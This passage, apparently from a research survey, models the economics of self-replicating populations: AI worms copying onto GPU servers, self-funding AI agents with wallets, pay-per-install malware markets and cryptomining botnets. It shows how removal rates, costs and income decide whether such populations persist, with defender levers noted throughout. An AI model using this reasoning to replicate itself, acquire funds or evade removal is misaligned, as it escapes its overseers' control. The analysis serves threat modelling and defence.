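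Palisade's targets were easy in a different way. Each had a single simple flaw, and the website's own files or database held the password needed to take over the server, which is rare in practice. The Palisade researchers respond that AI hacking skills are improving independently of their work, and that their main contribution is about what happens after a break-in. That is a fair defense of the copying results, but the success rates in the table still apply only to easy targets.

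None of the experiments included defenders who tried to remove the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the company-network study as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can hide. It adds that patching, isolating infected machines and dividing a network into segments would still block the worm's routes. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out stealth features and warn that an attacker could add them.

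Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure the Palisade researchers cite. If copies lasted ten days on average, the worm in the company network would have a reproduction number of about 2.5. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, that number would be about 0.25, far too low for the worm to persist. The share of vulnerable machines could therefore decide whether a worm persists, even where defenders take more than a week to respond.

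The need for GPUs also limits the number of useful targets, and the Palisade researchers agree that few internet-facing servers have suitable ones. They expect this limit to weaken as models shrink and more organizations install GPUs. Their results support the first part of the prediction. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more often than the older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has over four times as many parameters, and needed one GPU instead of two. However, the two models used different supporting software, so the improvement may not come entirely from the model.

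## How bought reproduction works: each new copy must be paid for

When a worm runs on a stolen GPU, the machine's owner pays the bills. A self-funding agent has to pay for its own server and model calls, and can spend only what is left over on another copy. If agents cover their costs but have too little left over to replace those that shut down, their population may still die out.

Qu and colleagues treat paying the bills and outpacing removals as two separate conditions. But both depend on income, because a population that buys its copies pays for new ones with the money left after running costs. The wallet model below combines the two conditions into a single break-even income. The derivation is new and unpublished, but it uses standard population mathematics.

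### Break-even income with a shared fund

Suppose each copy earns r dollars a day and spends c to keep running. The copies pay their surplus into a shared fund, which buys a new copy for K dollars whenever it can. N copies contribute (r − c)N dollars a day, which pays for (r − c)N/K new copies. The number of births per copy per day is therefore

b = (r − c)/K

and the birth-death equation becomes

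dN/dt = [(r − c)/K − δ]N

The population holds steady when the bracket is zero, which happens at an income of

r = c + δK

This is the break-even income. It consists of the running cost plus δK, the expected daily cost of replacing lost copies.

Suppose a copy costs $900 to create and $30 a day to run, and the removal rate is 1/60 per day, so copies last 60 days on average. Replacement then costs $15 per copy per day, and the break-even income is $45 a day. A copy that earns $40 a day makes a profit of $10 a day, or $600 over an average lifetime. That is too little to buy its $900 replacement, so the population shrinks even though every copy earns more than it costs to run.

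At $60 a day, each copy contributes $30 to the fund, enough to pay for a new copy every 30 days. The reproduction number is 2, and the population doubles in about 42 days. Growth is exponential because each new copy also earns $60 a day. Earnings stay at that level only until copies start to compete for the same customers.

The model also assumes that new copies start earning immediately. If they instead needed ten days to find their first customers, while the fund paid their bills, only about 85 per cent would last that long, and the break-even income would rise from $45 to about $53. Failed purchases have a similar effect. If a third failed and the money was lost, each working copy would cost $1,350, and the break-even income would be $52.50.

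Defenders can raise the break-even income by removing copies faster or by making new ones more expensive. Doubling either δ or K raises it to $60. Qu and colleagues suggest adding economic frictions for fully automated customers, which might include a fee for opening an account. A $300 fee per copy would raise break-even to $50 in this example. But if nobody removes any copies, δK is zero whatever a copy costs, so the fee slows growth without changing the income the population needs to persist.

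### When each copy has its own wallet

Qu and colleagues point out that a single shared wallet gives the developer a central point of control, because withdrawing the money hinders every copy. They also describe copies with independent wallets. Nobody can stop all of them by emptying one account, but when somebody removes a copy, its savings disappear with it.

Suppose a new copy starts with no savings and buys a child as soon as it has K dollars. Saving for each child takes

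T = K/(r − c)

days. The chance that a copy lasts T days is e^(−δT), the chance that it lasts 2T days is e^(−2δT), and so on. Adding these chances gives its expected number of children:

e^(−δT) + e^(−2δT) + e^(−3δT) + … = 1/(e^(δT) − 1)

This reproduction number equals 1 when e^(δT) = 2, or T = ln 2/δ. The break-even income is then

r = c + δK/ln 2

The number 2 also has a simpler explanation. After a copy buys a child, both have empty wallets, so the two are identical. Each period of saving therefore ends either with the copy's removal, which leaves no copies, or with a purchase, which leaves two. At break-even, where the population holds steady, a copy has an even chance of lasting long enough to buy a child.

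In the example, that gives copies about 42 days to save $900, and the break-even income is about $51.64 a day. This is $6.64 a day more than with a shared fund, and all of the difference covers lost savings. A copy at break-even holds about $398 on average while saving, and one wallet in 60 is lost each day, so the average loss is about $6.64 per copy per day.

To find the growth rate, note that the population multiplies by 2e^(−δT) every T days. Taking the logarithm and dividing by T gives

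growth rate = (ln 2)(r − c)/K − δ

The table compares the two arrangements for the same running cost, copy cost and removal rate.

| Daily income per copy | Shared fund | Separate wallets |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | Halves in 125 days | Halves in 77 days |
| $50 | Doubles in 125 days | Halves in about 550 days |
| $60 | Doubles in 42 days | Doubles in 108 days |
| $90 | Doubles in 14 days | Doubles in 23 days |

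At $50 a day, the population grows or shrinks depending on whether copies share a fund or keep separate wallets. At $60 it grows either way, but it can withstand fewer removals with separate wallets, because copies then have to last at least 43 days on average, compared with 30 with a shared fund.

The factor of ln 2, about 0.69, also appears in the study of dividing cells. *Non-genetic variability* (Levien, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares cells that all divide at the same age with cells that divide at random at a constant rate. For the same average time between divisions, the population with fixed timing grows only ln 2 times as fast as the one with random timing. Random timing speeds up growth because early divisions add more cells than late ones lose, since the extra cells start dividing too. Separate wallets impose much the same fixed timing on copies. Two copies with $450 each could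 buy a child today if they combined their money, but with separate wallets both have to keep saving.

*The two-clock problem in population dynamics* (Öcal and Stumpf, 2025) shows that a constant removal rate holds a population steady when it equals the rate at which the population would otherwise grow. Without removals, copies with separate wallets grow at a rate of (ln 2)(r − c)/K. Setting this equal to the removal rate δ confirms the break-even income found by counting children.

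The $51.64 figure also depends on money arriving steadily. A copy might instead earn exactly its $30 running cost on most days and occasionally get a job that pays $900. It could spend the $900 on a child at once, so it would never have savings to lose, and its average income would only need to be $45. Irregular income can help a population grow, as long as copies don't go bankrupt between large payments.

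Copies could also avoid most of the loss by moving their savings to a common account every day. This would bring break-even close to $45, but the account would have the same weakness as the shared fund. If every copy could spend from it, someone who captured one copy might be able to empty the account.

Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer arrangements that pay them, such as a dual wallet, in which each copy keeps a private balance and passes part of its surplus to the developer. If the developer took a fifth of all surplus, the break-even income with separate wallets would rise from $51.64 to about $57. A population that would otherwise have grown might then shrink.

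A single founder is likely to fail even when its income is well above break-even. At $60 a day, a founder that starts with no money has a 61 per cent chance of lasting the 30 days it needs to buy a child, and its line has about a 65 per cent chance of eventually dying out. If a backer gives it $900 at the start, it can buy a child immediately, and the chance of its line dying out falls to 42 per cent. This funding does not change the break-even income.

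### Bankruptcy and savings

In the model, copies with a steady income above c die only when somebody removes them. Real income varies, so a copy can also die because it can't pay its next bill. Crawley and Tanaka count copies that exhaust their compute budgets among the losses in their population equation, and assume that the population loses a constant fraction of its members each period. But for a copy that pays its own bills, the risk of bankruptcy depends on how much it has saved.

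A copy with $450 in its wallet and costs of $30 a day can survive 15 days without income. But the money doesn't prevent a ban, and the copy loses it if banned. Savings are therefore more useful when lean periods are common and bans are rare.

A copy is most vulnerable just after it reproduces, because both it and its child have empty wallets. Suppose copies earning $60 a day have separate wallets and are at different points in their saving when all income stops for 20 days. Each needs $600 to survive, and about 74 per cent have less. Copies sharing a fund that spends every dollar on new copies would do even worse, since they would have no reserve. A shared fund helps when one copy loses its customers and the others can pay its bills, but not when every copy's income stops at once.

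Copies could protect themselves by waiting to reproduce until they had a reserve as well as the price of a child, but this is expensive. Suppose each copy permanently keeps $900, enough for 30 days, and gives every child the same amount. The copy cost K includes the child's starting funds, so it doubles to $1,800, and the break-even income with separate wallets rises from $51.64 to about $73. If new copies have to build up the reserve themselves before they reproduce, the break-even income is about $61, but they have no protection while they are young.

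Levien and colleagues describe a gambler with a similar problem, who can repeatedly bet any share of a fortune and wins the amount staked more often than not. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected winnings, but the gambler is certain to go broke eventually. If the chance of winning each bet is 60 per cent, staking 20 per cent of the fortune each time gives the fastest long-run growth. The comparison fits a population best when good and bad periods affect all copies together, because if copies go bankrupt independently, the others can replace them.

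An agent can also make its savings last longer by spending less. Conway Research's *Automaton*, a design for AI agents that hold their own wallets, switches an agent to a cheaper model when its balance runs low and stops it when the balance reaches zero. In the example, cutting the running cost from $30 to $10 a day would make $450 last 45 days instead of 15. But a cheaper model may also earn less, which would make it harder for the agent to rebuild its savings.

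### Early programs that bought servers

Researchers at Delft University of Technology were designing programs of this kind before language models could run them. *Autonomous Self-replicating Code* (Bakker, v.d. Berg and Boodt, 2016) describes a program they built that was meant to relay traffic for the file-sharing network Tribler, sell the credit it earned for Bitcoin and rent more servers. Each copy would pay for its own next server before buying one for a child. A copy that couldn't afford its next server would send its remaining money to its parent.

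Two of their test servers show how much removal can depend on the host. One company banned its server for copyright infringement in less than a day. Another company's server was still running after using six times its bandwidth allowance. The banned server had not run out of money, and a larger balance would not have prevented the ban. In a population spread across both hosts, copies would be removed at very different rates depending on the host. The program was designed to favor hosts where its ancestors had succeeded.

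Bakker and colleagues never ran the complete cycle of earning and copying in public, partly because the market for Tribler credit was not ready. They acknowledged that the credit had no proven value, so they planned an automatic buyer to create demand for it. A program that sold credit to this buyer would have looked self-funding, but its money would have come from its backers.

In Tribler's *Dollynator*, a later program with a similar design, a copy instead keeps buying servers for its children until its own lease runs out. If it never renews, it doesn't need to save for further rent, and the cost of each lease counts as part of K. The population then persists if each copy buys at least one working successor, on average, before its lease ends. A copy's maximum lifespan is therefore known in advance, whereas a copy that renews its lease could in principle run forever.

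### EternalSeedBox without income

Dogariu and Pouwelse describe EternalSeedBox as the first self-replicating economic agent to acquire physical infrastructure through a commercial market. The claim is debatable, because Bakker and colleagues, in a project that Pouwelse supervised, had already automated buying a server and installing a copy. The newer work adds long simulations in which populations of nodes earn, spend, reproduce and die. The nodes follow fixed rules, so the results concern the economics of copying rather than the abilities of AI agents.

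Each node measures its wealth in days of rent, at €3.27 a day. With the default 90-day reserve and 40 per cent inheritance, a parent needs about 160 days of rent before it can reproduce. It then gives the child 70 days, including 30 already paid on the child's server, and keeps 90.

These rules explain what happened in the run without income. The first node's €10,000 could pay for 3,061 days of server rent, so a single node that never reproduced could have run for more than eight years. Copying divided this sum among more servers without adding to it, so the money supported 33 nodes for an average of 93 days each.

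Births ended within 25 days because no node could still reach the 160-day requirement. The most common lifespan was about 90 days, the amount a parent keeps after its last purchase. Smaller groups lived for about 60 or 30 days because the last children in each family inherited little or nothing beyond their first lease. One node lasted 151 days, helped by leftover money from expiring nodes. The observed lifespans closely match the rules, which is good evidence that the program managed its money as intended.

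### EternalSeedBox with income

In the run with income, the fleet kept replacing expired nodes for 510 days. The nodes ran their usual code, so the run tested much more than an equation would.

However, it gives little evidence of where the threshold lies. While income was flowing, nodes received roughly four or five times their rent, even with about half the payments going missing. With δ at zero, the break-even income equals the rent, so the population was far above break-even.

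Removals would have raised the break-even income considerably. Suppose somebody shut down one node in 60 each day and the node's money disappeared with it. With steady income and every node on the default settings, break-even in the wallet model would be about €9.50 a day, nearly three times the rent. The increase is this large because nodes hold large reserves, and a removal would destroy all of a node's reserve.

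The simulator also multiplied the total payout by the number of live nodes, so average income per node stayed about the same as the fleet grew. In a real market, a new node would add that much income only if it attracted new paying users. The run therefore could not show whether a growing fleet would run short of customers.

The fleet ranged from 40 to 80 nodes because the researchers' computer could handle only about 60 reliably. The simulator therefore stopped all income when the fleet reached 60 nodes and restored it when the number fell to 40. Nodes with enough savings kept reproducing for a while after each stop, which took the fleet to peaks of 70 to 83. Income returned only after roughly half the nodes had died, so this cap probably caused many of the run's 190 deaths.

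Dogariu and Pouwelse suggest that the fleet might also limit its own growth, because each birth divides the parent's money and leaves fewer nodes rich enough to reproduce. Dividing the money did stop births in the run without income. But if every new node keeps earning more than its rent, it can rebuild its savings, so division alone would delay births rather than limit the population.

The simulator also paid nodes unequally, and a small group of rich nodes produced much of the fleet's growth. About 160 of the 270 nodes in the lifespan data lived less than 80 days, while a few lasted more than 500. Nodes that happened to receive more money than most early on could buy a child and still have enough left to save quickly for another. The fleet survived despite the short lives of most nodes because some nodes always had a surplus.

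Real users might not pay enough to cover even the rent. Dogariu and Pouwelse calculate that the fleet's storage cost €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times the price of ordinary commercial storage. They expect its customers to be people who want content that other services refuse to host. Even those users would have little reason to pay once a download had finished, and the researchers leave the design of a payment system to future work.

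### Did the fleet evolve towards caution?

Dogariu and Pouwelse call the inherited setting that determines a node's reserve "caution". It starts at 0.5 and can range from 0.35 to 0.9. The reserve is 60 days of rent multiplied by one plus the caution value, or between 81 and 114 days of rent. Besides the random changes, each birth pulls the value slightly back towards 0.5.

Nodes with low caution values reproduced faster while income was coming in, and cautious nodes survived no better when it stopped. Dogariu and Pouwelse therefore conclude that selection favored low caution.

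The make-up of the population doesn't fully support that conclusion. When the range of caution values was divided into three bands, the middle band's share of living nodes fell from 43 to 16 per cent between day 90 and day 450. The low band rose to about 40 per cent, as the birth rates would suggest, but the high band rose to about 43 per cent. Faster reproduction by bold nodes can't explain why the most cautious band became the largest.

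The high band may have grown by chance. The fleet usually had no more than 80 nodes, and children resembled their parents, so one family that received generous payments early could have spread its caution value even if that value wasn't useful. Repeated runs would show whether the high band tends to grow.

The wallet model gives some reason to expect bold nodes to win under these conditions, because when income is high and nobody removes nodes, a larger reserve mostly delays the next birth. Dogariu and Pouwelse propose testing caution with longer periods of scarcity and no cap on the population. Also removing nodes at random would make the test more realistic, and might favor bold nodes even during scarcity, because a cautious node would lose more money when shut down.

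## Pay-per-install: malware whose spread is bought

EternalSeedBox rents its servers from the companies that own them. Criminals who want their malware on thousands of computers can also pay for each one, but the suppliers they pay have broken into the computers. This trade is called pay-per-install. The malware doesn't need to be able to copy itself, because its population lasts as long as somebody keeps buying machines. If the infected machines earn enough to pay for their replacements, the population can persist without outside money, like that of a self-funding agent.

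### How the market works

*Measuring Pay-per-Install*, by Caballero, Grier and colleagues, described the market in 2011. A client gives a provider a program, chooses the countries where it should run and pays for each machine that runs it. The provider's own small program, called a downloader or loader, fetches and starts the clients' programs on any machine it reaches.

Some providers spread the loader themselves, while others pay affiliates to spread it, for example by hiding it in pirated software, exploiting browser flaws or tricking people into running it. Each affiliate's loader carries an identifier, and the affiliate earns a commission only after the loader has run the clients' programs and reported back. Clients therefore don't need to know how to break into computers, and affiliates can earn money without having to find a way to profit from stolen passwords.

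The researchers infiltrated four services by writing programs that imitated their loaders. These programs requested the clients' malware but never ran it or reported an install, so that no affiliate would be paid. Between August 2010 and February 2011, the researchers collected more than a million files, of which 9,153 were distinct. They sent most requests through relays in 15 countries because the services sent different malware to different places.

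Of the 20 malware families that one security company saw most often in 2010, 12 appeared in this collection. Five did not, including the worm Conficker, and three were uncertain. Buying installs was therefore common among the leading families, but the result doesn't show what share of each family's infections was bought. Some of the 12 were kits with many independent owners, only some of whom may have used the services.

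Prices varied widely by country. The table compares the rates several services advertised around 2011 with those of ruzki, a later service. The figures come from TechRepublic's *Pay-per-install services provide access to thousands of compromised computers* and SecureLayer7's *Researchers discover a connection between ruzki pay per install services and PrivateLoader*.

| Price per thousand installs | Around 2011 | ruzki, 2022 |
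|---|---|---|
| United States | $100–180 | $1,000 |
| Europe | $20–160 (Britain $100–180) | $300 |
| Cheapest offer | $7–8, mostly in Asia | $70, for a worldwide mix |

These differences depend on both demand and how hard the machines are to obtain. A spam program needs little more than an internet address, and Caballero and colleagues found one, Rustock, in every region. Fake antivirus software needs victims who can read its warnings and pay for it, so its owners mostly bought machines in Europe and the United States.

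A buyer who pays a low price usually shares the infected machine with other programs. When the researchers ran one loader in a controlled environment, it set off a chain of downloads that installed many other programs within ten minutes, including loaders for a rival service. Every extra program makes the owner more likely to notice the infection and clean the machine. But providers and affiliates are paid per install, so they have a reason to sell more installs even though this shortens the life of those they have already sold.

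### The commercial trade in unwanted software

A more open version of the market distributes programs such as advert injectors, often bundled with free software. Developers paid roughly $0.10 to $1.50 per install and recovered the money from adverts or expensive subscriptions. *An Analysis of Pay-per-install Economics Using Entity Graphs* (Kotzias and Caballero, 2017) cites two findings from 2016 on the scale of this market. Google's Safe Browsing service issued three times as many warnings about unwanted programs as about malware. *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services* (Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero) found unwanted programs on 54 per cent of 3.9 million computers, although some of these would have come from download sites rather than pay-per-install services.

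Spanish companies have to publish their accounts, so Kotzias and Caballero could study the finances of three operations that ran their own pay-per-install services. The operations took in a total of €202.5 million between 2008 and 2015 and made €23 million in net income, about 11 per cent of revenue. With the same revenue, a 13 per cent rise in costs would have eliminated the profit. Revenue fell sharply in 2015, and the researchers conclude that defenses against unwanted programs had significantly affected the market.

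### A population with outside funding

Suppose an operator buys F installs a day and the machines produce no copies themselves. Defenders and owners remove each machine at rate δ, so

dN/dt = F − δN

The population settles where purchases equal removals, at

N = F/δ

If an operator buys 10,000 installs a month and each machine stays infected for a month on average, the population levels off at 10,000 machines. Starting from nothing, it reaches about 6,300 after one month and 9,500 after three. If the operator stops buying, it halves every 21 days.

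This model has no persistence threshold. No copy produces another, so the reproduction number is zero, but the population lasts as long as someone keeps buying installs. Doubling the removal rate would halve the population to 5,000 machines, whereas the same change could drive a worm or a self-funding population to extinction. A very small bought population may fall to zero by chance, but the next purchase restarts it.

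If each install costs p dollars, holding N machines costs pδN dollars a day. Around 2011, holding 10,000 machines with a one-month life cost $1,000 to $1,800 a month in the most expensive countries and $70 to $80 in the cheapest. At ruzki's 2022 prices, it would have cost $10,000 a month in the United States or $700 for the worldwide mix. Ruzki also sold exclusive access at a higher price. To be worth buying, an install that costs twice as much has to last twice as long or earn more while it lasts.

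Reports usually give the number of new infections rather than the number of computers infected at any one time. PrivateLoader, the loader behind the services ruzki and later InstallsKey, infected more than a million computers in 2023, or almost 3,300 a day, according to Tavares's *Hunting PrivateLoader*. At that rate, about 99,000 computers would have been infected at any one time if each infection lasted a month, and about 23,000 if it lasted a week. Tavares estimates that the rate in early 2024 was about 5,000 a day, based partly on the service's own advertising.

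### When the machines pay for their replacements

Now suppose the operator adds no money and spends everything the machines earn, after running costs, on new installs. This is the shared-fund model with the install price p as the copy cost K, so the reproduction number is

(r − c)/(δp)

The population persists only if a machine's lifetime profit, (r − c)/δ, is at least the install price.

The required profit is small because the machine's owner pays for the hardware and electricity. At 15 cents per install and a one-month life, each machine has to earn half a cent a day. At ruzki's price for the United States, it has to earn only about 3.3 cents a day. Whether it can earn that much depends on what the malware does.

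Many populations may get money from both sources. A steady inflow can then hold up a population that is below its threshold, as the daily launches do in the birth-death model. If the operator pays for F installs a day and each machine's profits buy b more a day, the population settles at F/(δ − b). Suppose an install costs 15 cents, a machine makes 10 cents over its lifetime and the operator pays for 10,000 installs a month. The population is then 30,000, compared with 10,000 if profits bought no installs. If lifetime profit rises to 14 cents, the population reaches 150,000, but it would still die out without the operator's money.

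An operation called Trapdoor may have paid for its own growth. According to *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, by Abel, Joye and colleagues at the security company HUMAN, people downloaded a harmless-looking Android app, which showed them fake update notices that led to a second app. The second app opened hidden web pages and collected money for adverts that nobody saw. Trapdoor's apps had more than 24 million downloads, and the researchers call the operation a "self-sustaining cycle of fraud".

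The revenue could pay for more advertising, but the researchers don't estimate its size or the cost of a new install, so it isn't clear whether the phones earned enough to pay for their own replacements. People also found the first apps in the Play Store without paid advertising, and these free installs could have kept the operation going even if the phones earned too little.

Some affiliates seem to have recovered the price of an install faster by reselling it. Caballero and colleagues saw one buy machines from the service GoldInstall and use them to run its loader for a rival, LoaderAdv, which paid affiliates for installs. They suspect it was profiting from the difference in price. Other affiliates bought installs from the same service they sold to. This could be profitable because a provider can charge several clients for a machine while paying only one affiliate, so the price to each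 client may be lower than the affiliate's commission. The affiliate could then recover its money almost immediately, but only until the provider noticed.

### Somebody still has to break in

Affiliates compromise machines one at a time, by contact, much as a worm does. Under pay-per-install, the malware's operator pays a supplier for this work, and the price rises when vulnerable machines become scarce.

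A simple calculation connects the two. Suppose each attempt costs an affiliate a dollars and succeeds with probability q. A machine then costs a/q dollars on average. If the provider sells it to m clients, each has to pay at least

p = a/(qm)

before anyone makes a profit. If an attempt costs one cent, one in 50 succeeds and five clients share each machine, the minimum price is 10 cents.

If defenders then halve the success rate by patching software or blocking malicious downloads, the minimum price doubles to 20 cents. An operator with a fixed budget can buy only half as many installs, so the population halves. A population whose machines each make 15 cents over their lifetime dies out, because its reproduction number falls from 1.5 to 0.75. The provider could keep the price at 10 cents by selling each machine to ten clients, but the extra malware would probably shorten the machine's life.

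Botmasters, the people who control botnets, can both buy and sell installs. Some sell installs as affiliates, using machines they have already infected. Tavares reports that PrivateLoader's operator used other loaders, including SmokeLoader, to enlarge its own botnet. If the operator paid for those machines with money from selling installs, part of PrivateLoader's growth was bought reproduction. The rest came mainly from websites that claimed to offer pirated software.

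### Loader services and police takedowns

The market was still active in 2026. *Untracked Nightmares*, published that September by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a pay-per-install operation that had run for at least two years. It reached gamers through YouTube channels and office workers through search results for common software. In two infections in April, the same loader installed three unrelated malicious programs, and in June it delivered two different ones. Unit 42 found more than 10,000 versions of the loader, but the number of files gives little indication of how many machines were infected.

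Since 2024, police in several countries have attacked such services in a campaign called Operation Endgame. The first action, in May 2024, took down more than 100 servers and shut down SmokeLoader, Bumblebee and other loaders, according to Riehle's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers*. Many more actions have followed. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that one in June 2026 took down 326 servers supporting the loaders SocGholish and Amadey and the password stealer StealC. Police seized another 235 servers in November, according to Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

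In the outside-funding model, shutting down a provider cuts F to zero for clients who have no other supplier. They can keep the machines they have already bought if their malware uses its own control servers. If those machines stay infected for a month on average, a population of 10,000 falls to about 25 after six months. A client who quickly finds another provider loses far fewer. Caballero and colleagues found that 7 of the 20 families they collected most often came from more than one service, although three of the 7 were kits that unconnected criminals could have been using.

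Shutting down a client's botnet is easier to reverse, because the client can buy new machines. At ruzki's worldwide price, replacing all 10,000 would cost $700, and at launch the service advertised a capacity of 20,000 installs a day. Providers are therefore a better target. There are fewer of them than malware families, and one loader can serve many groups. CyberInsider reports that the security company ESET identified 53 clusters of Amadey affiliates.

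But providers can also rebuild. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) notes that Bumblebee was a target again in May 2025. Police took down DanaBot in the same operation, but it was back six months later with new infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. StealC lost 102 servers in November 2026, only five months after the June action.

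Caballero and colleagues expected this in 2011 and recommended arresting the people who run the services. Police have since pursued the buyers too. SecurityWeek's *Europol Targets Customers of Smokeloader Pay-Per-Install Botnet* reports that they made five arrests in 2025 after finding SmokeLoader's customers in a database seized the year before. Some customers had been reselling access at a markup, according to Jones in The Register, so arresting one of them could cut off several other buyers.

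The number of servers seized is a poor measure of whether these operations work. Install prices would be a better one, because after a lasting increase each client could afford fewer infected machines, even if every provider eventually returned.

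## Cryptojacking and botnets that earn money

An operator who buys infected machines can keep replacing them only if they earn enough to cover the price. Measurements of botnets, the networks of infected machines that such operators control, suggest that many operators could do this. But the income went to people, who could spend it on new infections or keep it. If this was generally true, few botnets automatically turned income into new copies, as a self-funding population must.

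### How infected machines make money

In click fraud, infected machines load online adverts and click on them, and advertisers pay for the clicks as if real people had made them. According to Symantec, ZeroAccess, a large botnet of the early 2010s, had two sources of income, click fraud and Bitcoin mining. Other botnets send spam, or flood websites with traffic for customers who want those sites offline. Operators can also resell access to the infected machines, as in the pay-per-install trade.

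Spam earns very little per message. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of its spam to point to harmless copies of the advertised shops. Almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,700. The researchers estimated that the whole botnet could bring in about $3.5 million a year. Paying someone else to send the emails would have cost roughly ten times the sales revenue, so they suspected that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves. In *Show Me the Money* (2011), Kanich and colleagues used order numbers to estimate that seven spam-advertised pharmacy programs received more than 82,000 orders a month.

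Thieves can also take over an account instead of a machine. In 2024 the security company Sysdig introduced the term LLMjacking for using stolen login details to run language models at the account holder's expense, or to sell the access to others. Sysdig estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. An AI agent with a stolen account could cut its running cost, c, to almost nothing until the owner noticed the bill.

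### Why mining can pay a thief

Cryptojacking means mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computer without permission. Miners do a huge number of calculations for a chance to earn new coins. Most join a pool, which combines their computing power and divides the coins according to how much work each miner did.

*Botcoin* (Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2014) was the first large study of botnets that mined Bitcoin. It is also a chapter of Huang's 2017 thesis, *Using Crypto-currencies to Measure Financial Activities and Uncover Potential Identities of Actors*. Huang and colleagues ran malware in isolated environments to find the mining pool accounts it used, learned from some pool operators where those accounts' earnings went, and traced the payments through Bitcoin's public transaction record. They found that the botnets had earned at least $118,000, mostly in 2012 and 2013.

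The researchers traced about $8,300 of this to ZeroAccess. They estimated the mining used $19,710 of electricity, assuming each computer's processor drew 30 watts and power cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. On these assumptions, a computer running all day used 7.2 cents of electricity and earned about 3 cents. Anyone paying for the power would have lost about 4 cents a day, but the botnet's operators could keep the 3 cents because the computer's owner paid the bill.

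Mining income fell sharply as specialized hardware spread. By late November 2013, a basic computer could earn about 0.3 cents a day, and one with a good graphics card could earn 7.8 cents. Huang and colleagues distinguish mining that earns enough to pay for a whole botnet from mining that covers only its own extra costs. Mining can be worthwhile for a botnet that already commits click fraud, even if mining alone would never pay for the machines.

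Whether it could also have paid for replacements depends on how long the machines stayed infected. Huang and colleagues knew of no reliable estimate, but surges in mining activity suggested a median of about a week. If operators lost machines at a constant rate, the average would be about ten days. In that time, a computer earning 0.3 cents a day would make 3 cents, enough to buy three replacements in Asia at one cent each. In the United States, where an install cost 10 to 18 cents, 3 cents would cover less than a third of a replacement. These figures leave out the cost of servers and software.

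### A few campaigns earned most of the money

Criminals later moved to Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors can still mine competitively. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, analyzed 1.2 million malicious programs connected with mining. They extracted the wallet addresses that received the coins and looked up payments that mining pools had made public. They estimated the number of separate operations by grouping programs that shared wallets, servers or other infrastructure.

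The researchers found 2,235 Monero campaigns, which had mined about 741,000 coins, or 4.37 per cent of all Monero in circulation. The coins were worth about $58 million when the pools paid them out. Ten campaigns mined 60 per cent of the total, and one, which they named Freebuf, mined 22 per cent. About nine in ten campaigns mined fewer than 100 coins each. The totals are probably too low, because one popular pool did not publish its payments.

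The most successful campaigns were more likely to use pay-per-install services. The researchers found signs of them in 2 of the 15 largest campaigns, compared with about 26 of the 2,013 smallest. Successful operators may have bought installs with their earnings, or buying installs at the start may have made them successful. The data don't show which explanation is right. They also cover only three known services, so the true share of campaigns that used such services could be higher.

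Changes to Monero's mining algorithm were an unplanned test of whether operators would reinvest. After each change, malware that still used the old algorithm earned nothing. Operators who controlled their own botnets could send the machines an update, but those who had bought installs had to buy new ones. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil report that about 72 per cent of campaigns had stopped by the time of the April 2018 change, 89 per cent by October 2018 and 96 per cent by March 2019.

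They attribute most of these endings to the algorithm changes, which may overstate the effect because the percentages seem to include campaigns that had already ended, and 63 per cent of all campaigns lasted less than a year. Even so, many operators evidently chose not to pay to start again.

The outdated miners kept running, however, using their victims' electricity without earning anything for the operator. A self-funding agent that earned nothing would run out of money and shut down.

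Pools can also cut off a botnet's income by banning its wallet. After Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported Freebuf, one pool banned two wallets that had received work from 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses. Freebuf's operator moved to another pool, but payments fell considerably after the bans and the October algorithm change. Another botnet that Huang and colleagues studied responded to a ban by flooding the pool with traffic, which kept other users from mining for several hours. The pool restored the botnet's account.

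### ZeroAccess: fraud that could pay for installs

ZeroAccess is the clearest case of a botnet whose income could pay for its growth. Its operators recruited affiliates on Russian-language forums to infect computers. F-Secure's *ZEROACCESS* reports that affiliates were paid up to $500 per thousand installs in the United States and less elsewhere. F-Secure concludes that the operators could afford this because the infected machines earned them more than they paid the affiliates.

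Income estimates support that conclusion. Wyke (2013), of the security company Sophos, estimated that ZeroAccess earned $90,000 to $200,000 a day from click fraud. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that about a million ZeroAccess machines were online at any one time, so each would have earned 9 to 20 cents a day. At that rate, a machine would earn back a 50-cent commission in three to six days.

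Mining would have taken much longer to repay the commission. Wyke calculated that 500,000 machines could mine about $6,400 of Bitcoin a day at $100 a bitcoin. That is 1.3 cents per machine, so a machine would need 39 days to earn 50 cents. F-Secure puts mining at 17 per cent of the botnet's money-making activity. This is probably not a share of income, because on Wyke's figures mining would have brought in at most 13 per cent of the botnet's income even at $200 a bitcoin.

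These figures are estimates of what the botnet could earn, not what its operators received. Sophos's earlier estimate of more than $100,000 a day was for the botnet running at maximum capacity (The Register, 2012). The mining that Huang and colleagues observed averaged about 3 billion calculations a second, compared with 2,000 billion in Wyke's example. They saw only part of the botnet's mining, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that its operators earned as much as its capacity would allow.

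A botnet this profitable doesn't have to reinvest everything. If its operators spend a share s of the profits on installs at price p, the reproduction number is

s(r − c)/(δp)

and the population holds steady when

s = δp/(r − c)

Suppose a ZeroAccess machine earned 9 cents a day after other costs and stayed infected for a month. It would earn $2.70, so the operators could replace it for 50 cents and keep more than four fifths of the money. If they spent nothing on new infections, the reproduction number would be zero, however profitable the machines were.

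It is harder to establish where the money went. Huang and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the mining income they traced went straight to an exchange, typically within about a week. People can sell bitcoins for ordinary money on an exchange, but the public transaction record doesn't show what the operators bought with the proceeds. F-Secure saw screenshots of payments to affiliates, which are evidence that the operators paid for installs, but not of where that money came from.

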